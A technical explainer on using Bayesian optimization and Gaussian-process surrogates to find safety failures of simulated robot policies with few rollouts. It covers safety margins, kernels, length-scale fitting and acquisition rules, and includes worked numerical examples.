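# Bayesian optimization and learned surrogates for finding robot failures with few simulations

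## What failure search is and why each rollout counts

In failure search, an engineer tests the controller or learned model that drives a robot by looking for conditions in which the robot breaks a requirement, for example by dropping a cup it should lift or knocking over a glass. Most of this work happens in simulation, where a collision damages nothing. But each simulated run takes seconds to minutes, and a well-trained robot may fail in only a small share of them. Bayesian optimization and related methods reduce the number of runs needed. They fit a fast statistical model to the runs already made and use it to choose the next one.

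### Basic terms

A robot arm, for example, might have to lift a cup from a table that also holds a glass. The cup's position, the table's height and the camera's angle vary between tests. The *policy under test* is the software that turns camera images into arm movements. A *scenario* is one complete setting of the test conditions, written as a vector x. Here x holds four numbers, such as 12 cm and 30 cm for the cup's position, 74 cm for the table height and 35° for the camera angle. A *rollout* is one execution of the policy in one scenario, and the *budget* is the limit on the number of rollouts or their total cost.

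Testers usually treat the policy and its simulator as a black box, which means they choose x, run the rollout and look at the outcome. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) applies the term to any system whose model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. Mathematical tools can prove properties of small neural networks from their weights, but networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for them. Black-box testing works on networks of any size, but it can't provide proof, because a long run of successes raises confidence without ruling out a failure at an untested x.

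In the cup example, the tester fixes x before the arm moves. Corso and colleagues also cover disturbances that arrive throughout a run, such as someone nudging the table every second. Each nudge adds numbers to x, so the space to search grows exponentially with the length of the run.

### From a requirement to a safety margin

Suppose the requirement is "never come within 2 cm of the glass". The simulator records the gap d(t) between the arm and the glass at every time step t. The *safety margin* of the rollout is the smallest gap minus the permitted one:

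f(x) = min over t of d(t) − 2 cm

If the arm's closest approach is 5 cm, the margin is +3 cm. A closest approach of 2.1 cm gives a margin of +0.1 cm, which barely passes, and 1.4 cm gives −0.6 cm, which is a violation. *Falsification* is the search for a scenario with f(x) < 0.

Requirements are often combined with "and", "or" and "not". Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*, use the standard rules, which take the smaller of two margins for "and", take the larger for "or", and flip the sign for "not". If the arm must also raise the cup by 10 cm, the second margin is the greatest height reached minus 10 cm. An arm that stays 5 cm clear of the glass but lifts the cup only 4 cm then has margins of +3 cm and −6 cm, so it scores −6 cm. The rules don't account for units, however. In an example from Ghosh and colleagues,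 a quadcopter must stay below 3 m whenever its battery is under 30%. Its margin is the larger of (battery level − 0.3) and (3 − altitude), which compares a fraction with a length in metres. Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large magnitudes can dominate such a margin, and rescaling them requires ranges that the tester may not know in advance.

The idea of grading a pass comes from temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on signals over time. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, plotted two signals that both met the requirement to rise above 10 within two time units of dropping below −10. One met it comfortably, but the other "barely" did, and a little added noise made it fail. The paper's robustness degree distinguishes the two by measuring how large a disturbance each signal can tolerate before the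 yes/no verdict changes.

The same loss of information makes it harder to search for failures. If a policy has a *base failure rate* of 1%, meaning that it fails in 1% of randomly sampled scenarios, the chance that the first 20 random rollouts all pass is 0.99^20, or about 82%. Those 20 identical labels don't help the tester choose where to look next, but the margins might. If the gap to the glass shrinks from 6 cm to 1 cm as the cup moves to the left, the tester can try moving the cup further left. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) describes yes/no satisfaction as unsuited to falsification by stochastic optimization.

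Success-or-failure labels can be enough where failures are common. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language-action models, robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. It records only whether the robot grasped and lifted the object. The method cannot train its failure predictor until it has at least one success and one failure. Three of the four models tested fail in between a third and just over half of random scenes, so this takes a few rollouts. If the failure rate were 1%, it would take about a hundred on average.

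### The cost of random sampling

Random sampling is the simplest search and the baseline for judging other methods. If the base failure rate is p, then n independent rollouts all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. A 95% chance of at least one failure therefore requires ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) rollouts, rounded up. At one minute per rollout, that is 299 rollouts (about five hours) when p = 1% and 7 rollouts (7 minutes) when p = 35%.

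Published tests cover both ends of this range. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated car that learned to park by trial and error. Its training log contained failures in 2.6% of 5,099 episodes, but some of those failures dated from before the car had finished learning. When Xu and colleagues reran 4,547 of the configurations with the finished policy, 71 recorded failures became passes and 20 passes became failures, which left a failure rate of 1.4%. Kanwal and colleagues report far higher rates for the pick-up task: 35.6% for the model GR00T-N1.6, 36.7% for EO-1, 54.0% for π0 and 95.3% for OpenVLA. The table applies the formula to these rates, assuming one minute per rollout.

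| Base failure rate | Example | Rollouts for a 95% chance of one failure | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | illustration | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| 1% | illustration | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1.4% | parking policy, Xu and colleagues | 213 | 3.6 hours |
| 35.6% | GR00T-N1.6, Kanwal and colleagues | 7 | 7 minutes |
| 54.0% | π0, Kanwal and colleagues | 4 | 4 minutes |
| 95.3% | OpenVLA, Kanwal and colleagues | 1 | 1 minute |

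A base failure rate depends on both the policy and the range of scenarios the tester samples. Kanwal and colleagues placed one of seven objects inside a fixed rectangle on the table. A wider rectangle or more unusual objects would give different failure rates for the same models. They see no justification for a complex search on OpenVLA, because it fails in almost any scene.

The formula can also estimate the base failure rate from how often random sampling finds no failure. Ghosh and colleagues tested random sampling on a simulated two-dimensional reaching arm, with ten repetitions of 200 rollouts each. Three repetitions found no failure. A base failure rate of about 0.6% would produce that proportion, although ten repetitions support only a rough estimate.

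One failure is seldom enough to diagnose a weakness. To collect 30, a random sampler needs on average 86 rollouts if the failure rate is 35%, but 3,000 rollouts, or 50 hours of simulation, if it is 1%. Showing that failures are rare also takes many rollouts. If 299 random rollouts all pass, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the base failure rate is below 1%. Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound that Corso and colleagues quote for the same situation, is much looser and requires 18,445 passes for the same conclusion, or nearly 13 days of continuous simulation.

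Random rollouts have the practical advantage that they can run in parallel, because none depends on the result of another. A laboratory with a hundred copies of the simulator could finish 299 one-minute rollouts in about three minutes. A single physical robot has to run them one at a time, and somebody must put the cup back after every attempt. Kanwal and colleagues call large failure searches on real robots currently impractical because of cost, reset effort, safety risks and hardware constraints. Choosing the next rollout carefully therefore helps most when rollouts take a lot of time, money or effort and failures are rare, or when the tester wants to collect many failures.

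### The search loop

To choose well, the tester needs a prediction for scenarios that nobody has run. A *surrogate* supplies it. This is a cheap model, fitted to past rollouts, that predicts the safety margin or the chance of failure anywhere in the scenario space. The classic choice is a *Gaussian process*, which gives both a mean prediction and an uncertainty for every scenario. *Bayesian optimization* is the loop that results when a surrogate of this probabilistic kind chooses each new rollout:

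1. Run the policy in a few randomly chosen scenarios and record the safety margins.
2. Fit the surrogate to these results.
3. Score a large set of candidate scenarios with an *acquisition function*, a formula that uses the surrogate's predictions to rate how useful each rollout would be.
4. Run the policy in the candidate with the best score.
5. Add the new margin to the data, refit the surrogate and return to step 3 until the budget runs out.

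For the cup, the tester might start by simulating 10 random scenes. The surrogate then quickly predicts margins for 10,000 candidate scenes, and the simulator runs only one of them. If the arm passes the glass with 0.4 cm to spare where the surrogate predicted 3 cm, the refitted surrogate predicts smaller margins for similar scenes, and the next scene chosen may be one of those.

Fitting a surrogate and using it to score candidate scenarios also takes time. Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues (2022), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization*, distinguish model-based methods from direct search, which evaluates scenarios without building a model of the margin, and they recommend model-based methods for systems that are slow to simulate. If fitting and scoring take two seconds and a rollout takes a minute, the surrogate adds about 3% to the run time. If a rollout takes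 a hundredth of a second, random sampling can complete 200 rollouts in those two seconds.

Many variations keep the same basic structure. Kanwal and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with a decision tree or a random forest (a set of decision trees whose predictions are combined), and they start with scenes that are far apart. Ghosh and colleagues add a second stopping condition. If even the surrogate's pessimistic predictions are above zero for every scenario, they conclude that, with high probability, no failure exists. That conclusion depends on an assumed limit on how irregular the margin can be, which a tester can rarely confirm for a black box.

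### Origins

The method grew out of the testing of hybrid systems in control engineering, where continuous motion mixes with discrete switches such as gear changes. Once a requirement had a numerical margin, engineers could treat testing as an optimization problem. *Linear Hybrid System Falsification With Descent* (2011) describes replacing the question of whether a falsifying trajectory exists with a search for the trajectory with the lowest robustness, which any general-purpose optimizer can work on. Early choices included simulated annealing, a random walk that sometimes accepts a worse point to escape a local minimum.

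Bayesian optimization, an older technique for functions that can be evaluated only a few times, entered falsification in the 2010s. Ghosh and colleagues justified it by arguing that earlier optimizers made no use of previous simulation results. One of the methods they name, the evolutionary algorithm CMA-ES, does adapt its sampling to earlier results, but it doesn't model the margin across the whole scenario space. They also applied Bayesian optimization to controllers trained by reinforcement learning to move the reaching arm and to drive a small car up a hill. Adoption was slow, and in 2022 Ramezani and colleagues wrote that falsification researchers had given the technique little attention, partly because it has difficulty with scenarios that have many parameters.

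Recent work focuses on learned policies and often replaces the Gaussian process. Xu and colleagues describe one line of work that trains a neural network on pass/fail records from the policy's training. Their own surrogate, from October 2026, predicts how a whole episode would unfold and estimates the chance of failure from that prediction. Kanwal and colleagues extended surrogate search to vision-language-action models in June 2026.

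### What a search may be for

The best next rollout depends on why the tester is running the loop. A developer mid-project may want to find one failure quickly, repair it and search again. Any x with f(x) < 0 meets that need, and the loop that Ramezani and colleagues describe stops as soon as it finds one.

To judge how badly a robot can fail, we need the worst failure, the scenario x with the lowest margin, so the search must continue after the first violation. Ghosh and colleagues return this scenario and treat a lower margin as more dangerous. But the scenario with the lowest margin may be very unlikely, such as a camera being knocked sideways by 60°. Corso and colleagues therefore define a separate task, finding the most likely failure, which is the failing scenario with the highest probability under a model of the robot's surroundings.

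A team that plans to retrain its policy needs many different failures, but falsification tends to converge on a single failure and leave the rest unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). Kanwal and colleagues point out that repeated failures in nearly identical scenes have little diagnostic value. One of their algorithms scores each candidate on its predicted chance of failure and its distance from the scenes already run.

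The most demanding goal is to map the whole region where the policy fails, f(x) < 0. Combined with the probability of each scenario, the map yields an overall probability of failure, which Corso and colleagues consider important for acceptance and certification. In 2018, Ghosh and colleagues left finding such regions to future work. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that a search for the failure probability also accomplishes the other standard tasks, because it finds failures along the way and the most likely one can then be read from the result. This is true if the budget is large enough, but a map requires rollouts along the border between success and failure and in areas that merely look safe, and most of those rollouts don't help a developer who wants a single failure.

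Suppose that after 20 rollouts the surrogate predicts a margin of −2 cm for cups right beside the glass, and its predictions for low tables are very uncertain. A tester who wants one failure, or the worst one, would test a cup right beside the glass next. If that rollout fails as predicted, a tester who wants variety or a map would learn more from a low table than from another cup in the same spot.

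## Modelling the safety margin with a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process, which geostatisticians call Kriging, assumes that similar scenarios have similar safety margins. If the arm clears the glass by 3 cm with the cup in one spot, it will probably clear it by about 3 cm with the cup a few millimetres away, but that rollout is little help in predicting the margin with the cup at the other end of the table. The model treats the margins in any set of scenarios as random numbers with a joint normal distribution. Each rollout fixes one of these numbers, and the rules of probability then give a mean and a standard deviation for each of the others.

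### Prior mean, kernel and length scale

Before the first rollout, the tester chooses a *prior mean* m, the margin to expect in a scenario with no data nearby. The tester also chooses a *kernel* k(x, x′), the covariance between the margins in scenarios x and x′. It is large when the two margins tend to be high or low together. The most common kernel is the squared exponential, which for a single parameter is

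k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

Here σ is the prior standard deviation, or how far margins typically lie from m, and ℓ is the *length scale*, which sets how quickly the correlation between margins falls with distance. The margins at two points one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61. The correlation is 0.14 at two length scales and 0.01 at three, so a rollout has little effect on predictions more than about two length scales away. Definitions of ℓ vary. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the 2 in the denominator, so a length scale of 0.2 here corresponds to 0.28 in that paper.

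The prior mean matters most where there are no rollouts. Ghosh and colleagues set it to zero because they assume no knowledge of the system. But a safety margin of zero is the border between passing and failing, so every unexplored scenario gets a 50% predicted chance of failure. With a prior mean of 0.5 and a prior standard deviation of 0.5, the chance is 16%.

### Predicting an untested scenario

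Suppose the tester has run n rollouts and recorded their margins in a list y. Let K be the n × n table of kernel values between the scenarios already run, and let k(x) be the list of kernel values between a new scenario x and each of them. If rollouts are noise-free, the *posterior mean* μ(x) and *posterior variance* s²(x) are

μ(x) = m + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − m)

s²(x) = σ² − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)

The first formula starts from the prior mean and adds a weighted sum of the observed deviations from it, usually with the most weight on nearby rollouts. The matrix K⁻¹ keeps two rollouts in almost the same scenario from counting as independent evidence. The second formula starts from the prior variance and subtracts the amount by which the rollouts reduce it. This formula doesn't contain y, so as long as the kernel stays fixed, the uncertainty depends only on where the tester has run rollouts, and a surprising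 result doesn't increase it. If the policy behaves differently on each rollout, the tester adds a noise variance to the diagonal of K.

An example with two rollouts can be worked by hand. Let x be the cup's position, scaled to run from 0 to 1, with margins in centimetres. The prior mean is 0.5, σ is 0.5 and ℓ is 0.2. In the two rollouts, the arm has a margin of 0.8 at x = 0.2 and 0.2 at x = 0.8.

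1. The two rollouts are 0.6 apart, so their covariance is 0.25 × exp(−0.36/0.08) = 0.0028. K therefore has 0.25 on the diagonal and 0.0028 elsewhere.
2. The deviations from the prior mean are +0.3 and −0.3. Because they are equal and opposite, K⁻¹(y − m) simplifies to ±0.3 / (0.25 − 0.0028), or +1.213 and −1.213.
3. The point x = 0.5 is 0.3 from both rollouts, and each kernel value is 0.25 × exp(−0.09/0.08) = 0.081. The two contributions to the mean cancel, which leaves 0.50. The variance is 0.25 − 2 × 0.081² / (0.25 + 0.0028) = 0.198, so the standard deviation is 0.44.
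4. The point x = 0.95 has a kernel value of 0.1887 with the nearer rollout and 0.0002 with the farther one. The mean is 0.5 + 1.213 × (0.0002 − 0.1887) = 0.27. The farther rollout barely affects the variance, which is about 0.25 − 0.1887² / 0.25 = 0.108, for a standard deviation of 0.33.

The predicted chance of failure is the probability that a normal variable with the predicted mean and standard deviation is below zero. This is 13% at x = 0.5 and 20% at x = 0.95. The standard deviation at the midpoint has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.44, because both rollouts are one and a half length scales away.

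### Choosing the kernel and fitting its length scales

The squared-exponential kernel assumes that the margin is a perfectly smooth function of x, with derivatives of every order. Few robots behave so regularly. The Matérn family relaxes the assumption, and its most popular member, Matérn-5/2, requires only two derivatives. With r for the distance between the scenarios, it is

k(r) = σ² (1 + √5 r/ℓ + 5r²/(3ℓ²)) exp(−√5 r/ℓ)

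At a distance of one length scale, the Matérn-5/2 kernel gives a correlation of 0.52, compared with 0.61 for the squared-exponential kernel, so its predictions become uncertain sooner as x moves away from a rollout. In the two-rollout example, with the same length scale, it predicts a margin of 0.29 with a standard deviation of 0.37 at x = 0.95. The difference between the kernels is modest here, but it grows when the margin bends sharply between rollouts. In *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems*, Silvetti, Policriti and Bortolussi (2017) preferred a kernel derived from neural networks because it performed better in their tests.

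Most scenarios have several parameters, and the margin may depend strongly on one and hardly at all on another. The usual remedy is to give each parameter its own length scale ℓᵢ, which replaces (x − x′)²/ℓ² with the sum of (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²/ℓᵢ². If the length scale is 5 cm for the cup's position and 20 cm for the table's height, moving the cup by 5 cm reduces the correlation as much as raising the table by 20 cm. A parameter with a very long length scale has almost no influence on the prediction, which is why the technique is called *automatic relevance determination*.

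The tester rarely knows these numbers in advance and estimates them from the rollouts, usually by maximizing the *marginal likelihood*, the probability density that the model assigns to the observed margins:

log p(y) = −½ (y − m)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − m) − ½ log det K − (n/2) log 2π

The first term penalizes settings that make the observed margins unlikely, and the second penalizes very flexible settings, which could fit almost any data. Liao and colleagues maximize this quantity again after every trial of a real robot arm, with length scales for the object's position, the table's height and the camera's viewpoint.

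### Why combined requirements produce kinks

In the cup task, the combined margin is the smaller of the clearance and lift margins. Suppose that each centimetre the cup moves towards the glass reduces the clearance margin by 1 cm and increases the lift margin by 1 cm, since the arm has less far to reach. The combined margin first rises with the lift margin, then falls with the clearance margin, with a sharp corner where the two lines cross.

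A single Gaussian process with a smooth kernel fits this corner badly. A long length scale rounds it off and distorts the prediction on either side. A short one can follow it, but each rollout then constrains the prediction over a smaller neighbourhood everywhere, even where the margin is smooth. Requirements joined by "or" cause more trouble, because the larger of two margins has corners that point downwards, and the lowest margin, which is the target of the search, may lie exactly in one.

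Ghosh and colleagues avoid the problem by fitting one Gaussian process to each part of the requirement and combining the predictions. For each part they compute a pessimistic margin, the posterior mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. They combine these values with the same minimum and maximum rules used for real margins, and run the scenario with the lowest result. If the predicted clearance is 3 cm with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, and the predicted lift margin is 4 cm with a standard deviation of 2.5 cm, the pessimistic values at two standard deviations are +2 cm and −1 cm. The combined value is the lower of the two, −1 cm, which identifies the lift as the weak point.

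They showed the benefit of using separate processes on a function with a known minimum, the larger of sin(w) + 0.65 and cos(w) + 0.65 for w between 0 and 10. The minimum, about −0.06, lies at a corner where the two curves cross, and the function is negative on only 1.6% of the range. They repeated the search 15 times, each time with five random starting points and 50 further evaluations. With separate processes for the sine and the cosine, the search settled on the minimum after about five evaluations in every repetition. With a single process, it took more than 35 evaluations, and in five repetitions it never reached the minimum.

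Separate processes don't remove every corner. The clearance margin is itself a minimum over time, so it can have a corner where the moment of closest approach switches from one part of the movement to another. Separate processes also don't remove sudden jumps, such as those when the gripper makes or loses contact.

### What the guarantee assumes

Ghosh and colleagues prove that their stopping rule, which clears a policy once the combined pessimistic margin is above zero everywhere, is correct with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof requires a particular multiple of the standard deviation:

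√β = Σ Bᵢ + 4η √(1 + ln(1/δ) + Σ Iᵢ)

Here η is the noise level and Iᵢ measures how much information the rollouts carry about part i. The noise must have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The crucial quantity is Bᵢ, an upper limit on how large and how irregular the margin of part i can be, measured relative to the kernel. (The technical term is a bound on its norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space.)

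In the two-rollout example, this limit determines whether the scenario at x = 0.5 counts as safe. With one part and no noise, the multiple is B. If B is 1, the pessimistic margin is 0.50 − 0.44 = +0.06, and the scenario counts as safe. If B is 2, the margin is −0.39 and the scenario remains open. A tester can learn from rollouts that an assumed B is too small, but can't confirm that it is large enough, because the margin may dip more sharply in an untested stretch. A margin with a corner or a jump has no finite B under the squared-exponential kernel, so the guarantee, like the search, needs separate processes. The theorem also takes the kernel as given, whereas in practice the tester fits its length scales to the same data.

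Under the same assumptions, the search can also approximate the worst failure. After enough rollouts, the lowest margin found is within any chosen tolerance of the true lowest margin. Halving the tolerance requires at least four times as many rollouts.

### Tests on simulated robots

Ghosh and colleagues tried the method on three simulated systems and repeated every search ten times. In the first, a car travelling at 3 m/s has to stop before an obstacle 5 m away, and each scenario is a set of 100 sensor readings, each off by up to half a metre. This requirement has only one part, so they compared an ordinary Gaussian process with random sampling. The second system is the two-dimensional reaching arm, which must reach its goal or avoid unnecessary rotation. Its scenarios vary the goal and disturb the arm's state and velocity. The third is the hill-climbing car from the standard Mountain Car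 exercise. It must either reach the top quickly or stay near its start and within a speed limit.

The paper shows failure counts only in bar charts but gives the lowest margins as numbers. The table lists these margins, averaged over the ten searches. For Mountain Car, the table includes only one of the two controllers tested, the one trained with the reinforcement-learning method PPO.

| System | Scenario parameters | Rollouts per search | Separate processes | Single process | Random sampling |
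|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking car | 100 | 250 | one part only | −0.0138 | −0.0067 |
| Reaching arm | 6 | 200 | −0.1283 | −0.1212 | not stated |
| Mountain Car (PPO) | 5 | 200 | −0.5435 | −0.3902 | −0.0438 |

On the reaching arm, the single process found a worst failure almost as severe as the separate processes did, though its results varied more between repetitions (standard deviation of 0.0042 against 0.0006). Separate processes also found more failures. The gap was widest on Mountain Car, where the single process found fewer failures than random sampling did, although its worst failure was more severe. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the low count to a model so far from the true margin that its suggestions were worse than random ones. For the second controller, the single process and random sampling found similar numbers of failures.

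### Later and parallel work on several requirements

A year earlier, Silvetti and colleagues had published a related method that also fits one process per part, but converts each prediction into a probability of passing and multiplies the probabilities. If the arm has a 90% chance of clearing the glass and a 90% chance of lifting the cup, the combined chance is 81%. This is correct only if the two are independent, which the minimum and maximum rules don't assume. In their demonstration, one part of the requirement had a smooth margin that never came near zero, and the other had two narrow dips below zero. Finding a failure took 17 evaluations on average with separate processes and 55 with a single process, many of them far from the dips.

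Mathesen, Pedrielli and Fainekos (2021), in *Efficient Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Multiple Conjunctive Requirements*, give another reason to keep the parts separate. Suppose a car must stay below 20 mph and its engine below 4,000 rpm. If the car is 5 mph under its limit, the combined margin stays at 5 until the engine is within 5 rpm of its limit, so before then the margin doesn't reflect the rising engine speed. Their algorithm, minBO, models each part and calculates how much a new rollout is expected to lower the smallest margin seen so far. On a two-parameter test function with three parts, it ended 0.41 above the true minimum after 50 evaluations, compared with 6.34 for a single Gaussian process. With three parameters and 80 evaluations, the figures were 3.68 and 6.67. Units still matter because minBO compares the parts' expected improvements as raw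 numbers, and an improvement in rpm can easily look larger than one in mph.

Fitting a Gaussian process to every part of a requirement takes a lot of computation when there are many parts. *Inside the Box* (Khandait, 2022) trains a classifier to predict which part has the lowest margin in a given scenario, and fits processes only to the two most likely parts. One benchmark simulates five cars in a line and requires all four gaps between them to stay above a minimum. The method needed 211 simulations on average to find a violation, compared with 801 for random sampling. For a neural network that levitates a magnet, under a requirement with three parts, it needed 47 compared with 713. These results don't isolate the benefit of separate models, because the method wasn't compared with a single process fitted to the whole requirement.

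Other researchers have replaced the Gaussian processes with generative networks, which are neural networks that learn to propose test inputs. *Falsification of Multiple Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Online Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) starts with one network per requirement and then develops variants that need less computation. *Unified Search for Multi Requirement Falsification for Cyber Physical Systems* (2025) also uses a generative network, and tests all requirements together to avoid repeating computation by testing them in sequence.

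### Too few rollouts and badly fitted length scales

A Gaussian process can make wrong predictions with low uncertainty, most often because its length scale is poor. The table repeats the two-rollout example with three length scales. The last column gives the marginal likelihood, which fitting would maximize.

| Length scale | Prediction at x = 0.5 | Prediction at x = 0.95 | Marginal likelihood |
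|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 ± 0.50 | 0.50 ± 0.50 | 0.444 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 ± 0.44 | 0.27 ± 0.33 | 0.442 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 ± 0.09 | 0.11 ± 0.09 | 0.321 |

With a length scale of 0.05, the two rollouts have no visible effect on either prediction, and the search is close to random sampling. With 0.6, the predicted margin at x = 0.5 is more than five standard deviations above zero, so the model almost rules out a failure there, although neither rollout is within 0.3 of that point. Two rollouts are too few to tell which length scale is right, since their likelihoods under the two values differ by a factor of less than 1.4.

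More starting rollouts reduce this risk. In Ghosh and colleagues' sine and cosine test, five starting points were too few for the single process, and part of the true curve lay outside its 95% uncertainty band. Liao and colleagues run 30 of their 100 trials on random scenarios before using the model to choose any. They also tried averaging predictions over 128 plausible kernel settings instead of using only the best-fitting one. This guards against false confidence but requires more computation.

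### Computing time

Both prediction formulas need the inverse of K, and the time to compute it grows with the cube of the number of rollouts. Fitting the length scales repeats this computation for every setting tried, and the search loop repeats the fit after every rollout, so the search's total work grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of rollouts. If a requirement has five parts, each with its own process, the work is five times as much. For 300 one-minute rollouts this hardly matters, because an ordinary computer inverts a 300 × 300 matrix in milliseconds.

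With fast simulators or thousands of rollouts, the model's computations can take longer than the simulations. Silvetti and colleagues tested a simulated automatic transmission and found a violation of one requirement after 8.5 simulations on average, compared with 43 for the best of three conventional samplers. But their search took 9.1 seconds and the sampler took 4.9. In Khandait's five-car benchmark, simulation accounted for 21% of the running time. At that rate, 211 simulations took as long as about 1,010 would have taken without a model, more than the 801 that random sampling needed. On the magnet benchmark, the search still saved time, as its 47 simulations took about as long as 126 would have taken without a model.

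Testers can reduce the computation by refitting the length scales less often or, as Silvetti and colleagues suggest, by using sparse approximations that summarize many rollouts with a smaller set of points. But when Liao and colleagues refitted every three trials instead of every trial, the model took longer to predict accurately.

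## Rules for choosing the next scenario

An acquisition function scores each scenario using the Gaussian process's mean μ(x) and standard deviation s(x). In the two-rollout example with a length scale of 0.2, the model predicted a margin of 0.50 ± 0.44 cm at x = 0.5 and 0.27 ± 0.33 cm at x = 0.95. The margin is probably lower at x = 0.95 but more uncertain at x = 0.5, so the choice between these two positions for the next rollout depends on how much weight the acquisition function gives to uncertainty.

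### Rules that look for low margins

The simplest rule for failure search runs the scenario with the highest *probability of failure*:

P(f(x) < 0) = Φ(−μ(x) / s(x))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The result is 13% at x = 0.5 and 20% at x = 0.95, so the rule chooses x = 0.95. This rule suits a tester who wants one failure quickly, because it maximizes the chance that the next rollout fails. Silvetti and colleagues base their search on this probability. They treat falsification as estimating where the margin is negative, and favour regions where a violation is likely over the single point with the lowest margin.

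*Expected improvement* is the average amount by which the next rollout would lower the smallest margin seen so far, τ. A rollout that ends above τ counts as zero improvement. The formula is

EI(x) = (τ − μ(x)) Φ(z) + s(x) φ(z), with z = (τ − μ(x)) / s(x)

where φ is the standard normal density. In the example, τ is 0.2, from the rollout at x = 0.8.

1. At x = 0.5, z is −0.67, and the expected improvement is −0.300 × 0.250 + 0.445 × 0.318 = 0.066 cm.
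2. At x = 0.95, z is −0.22, and the expected improvement is −0.071 × 0.414 + 0.328 × 0.390 = 0.098 cm.

This rule also chooses x = 0.95. It suits a search for the worst failure because it rewards every further drop in the margin. A related rule, probability of improvement, scores a scenario only by the chance Φ(z) that its margin falls below τ. Ramezani (2022), in *On Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, points out that this rule ignores the size of the improvement, so the search can get trapped in a local minimum. If the margins are very noisy, τ may be low only by chance, and Ramezani suggests using the lowest predicted mean instead.

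The *lower confidence bound* is the pessimistic margin from Ghosh and colleagues' method:

LCB(x) = μ(x) − κ s(x)

The tester sets the weight κ, and the search runs the scenario with the lowest bound. With κ = 3, the bound is 0.50 − 3 × 0.445 = −0.83 cm at x = 0.5 and 0.27 − 3 × 0.328 = −0.71 cm at x = 0.95. This rule selects x = 0.5, unlike the other two rules.

This happens because a weight of 3 compares the two positions by very unlikely outcomes. The chance of a margin more than three standard deviations below the mean is about 0.1% at either position, and that far below the mean, the wider spread at x = 0.5 outweighs its higher mean. Expected improvement averages over all outcomes, so such rare ones add little to it. With κ = 1, the lower confidence bound also chooses x = 0.95, and it switches to x = 0.5 at κ ≈ 1.96. A large weight makes sense if the tester wants the worst failure and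 must not miss it, or hopes to show that no failure exists. If the tester wants to find a first failure quickly, a large weight uses rollouts on positions that will probably pass.

*Thompson sampling* draws one random function f̃ from the Gaussian process and runs the scenario where f̃ is lowest. Each draw is a complete curve of margins consistent with the rollouts so far. If x = 0.5 and x = 0.95 are the only candidates, it chooses x = 0.95 in 64% of draws and x = 0.5 in 36%. The lowest point varies from draw to draw, so repeated draws spread the chosen scenarios over the places where the minimum could plausibly be. This helps a tester who wants several different failures, though the spread shrinks as the model becomes more certain of one minimum.

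A real search scores the whole table rather than two positions. Expected improvement, the probability of failure and the lower confidence bound with κ = 3 would all choose the edge of the table, x = 1.0, where the model predicts 0.32 ± 0.40 cm. Uncertainty tends to be high at edges because they have rollouts on only one side. Testing edges is often useful in falsification, since Ramezani reports that extreme parameter values frequently violate requirements. With many parameters, finding the best-scoring scenario is itself an optimization problem. Corso and colleagues describe searches that solve it with simulated annealing or by scoring a well-spread set of candidates.

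### After the first failure

Rules designed to find a global minimum waste simulations once the search has found a failure. Suppose the lowest margin so far is −1.5 cm, with the cup beside the glass. The model predicts −1.5 ± 0.2 cm for a position a few millimetres away and −0.5 ± 0.4 cm for a position on the far side of the table. The expected improvement is 0.08 cm for the nearby position and 0.0008 cm for the far one. The far position has an 89% chance of failing and might reveal a second weakness, but its expected improvement is tiny because a margin of −0.5 cm is no improvement on −1.5 cm.

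Rules designed for falsification replace the moving target τ with a fixed threshold of zero, so any violation counts in full. Ramezani similarly adapts the acquisition function to look for any falsifying point instead of the global minimum.

If the search continues after finding a failure, a rule with a fixed threshold keeps repeating that failure, because scenarios right next to it have a predicted chance of failure close to 100%. One remedy is the distance term that Kanwal and colleagues add to their score. Another is to draw a random function, as in Thompson sampling, but choose at random among the scenarios where the function is negative instead of taking its lowest point.

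Some requirements apply only under a condition, such as "while the arm holds the cup, it stays 2 cm from the glass". A rollout in which the arm never grasps the cup passes trivially, without testing the clearance. Silvetti and colleagues modify the confidence-bound rule for such requirements so that the search concentrates on scenarios where the condition holds.

### Rules that build a map

Because a map of the failure region depends on where the margin crosses zero, *level-set rules* favour scenarios that are both uncertain and close to that border. A common one is the straddle score:

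straddle(x) = 1.96 s(x) − |μ(x)|

As long as every predicted mean is positive, the straddle rule makes the same choices as a lower confidence bound with κ = 1.96. The two rules differ once the model predicts failures. For a scenario with a prediction of −3 ± 0.5 cm, the lower confidence bound is −3.98 cm, so the confidence-bound rule strongly favors it. Its straddle score is only −2.02 cm, so a level-set search chooses scenarios near the border between success and failure instead.

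Other level-set methods divide the scenario space into boxes and fit a Gaussian process to each. They label a box safe or failing when all its plausible margins are on the same side of zero, and split the remaining boxes.

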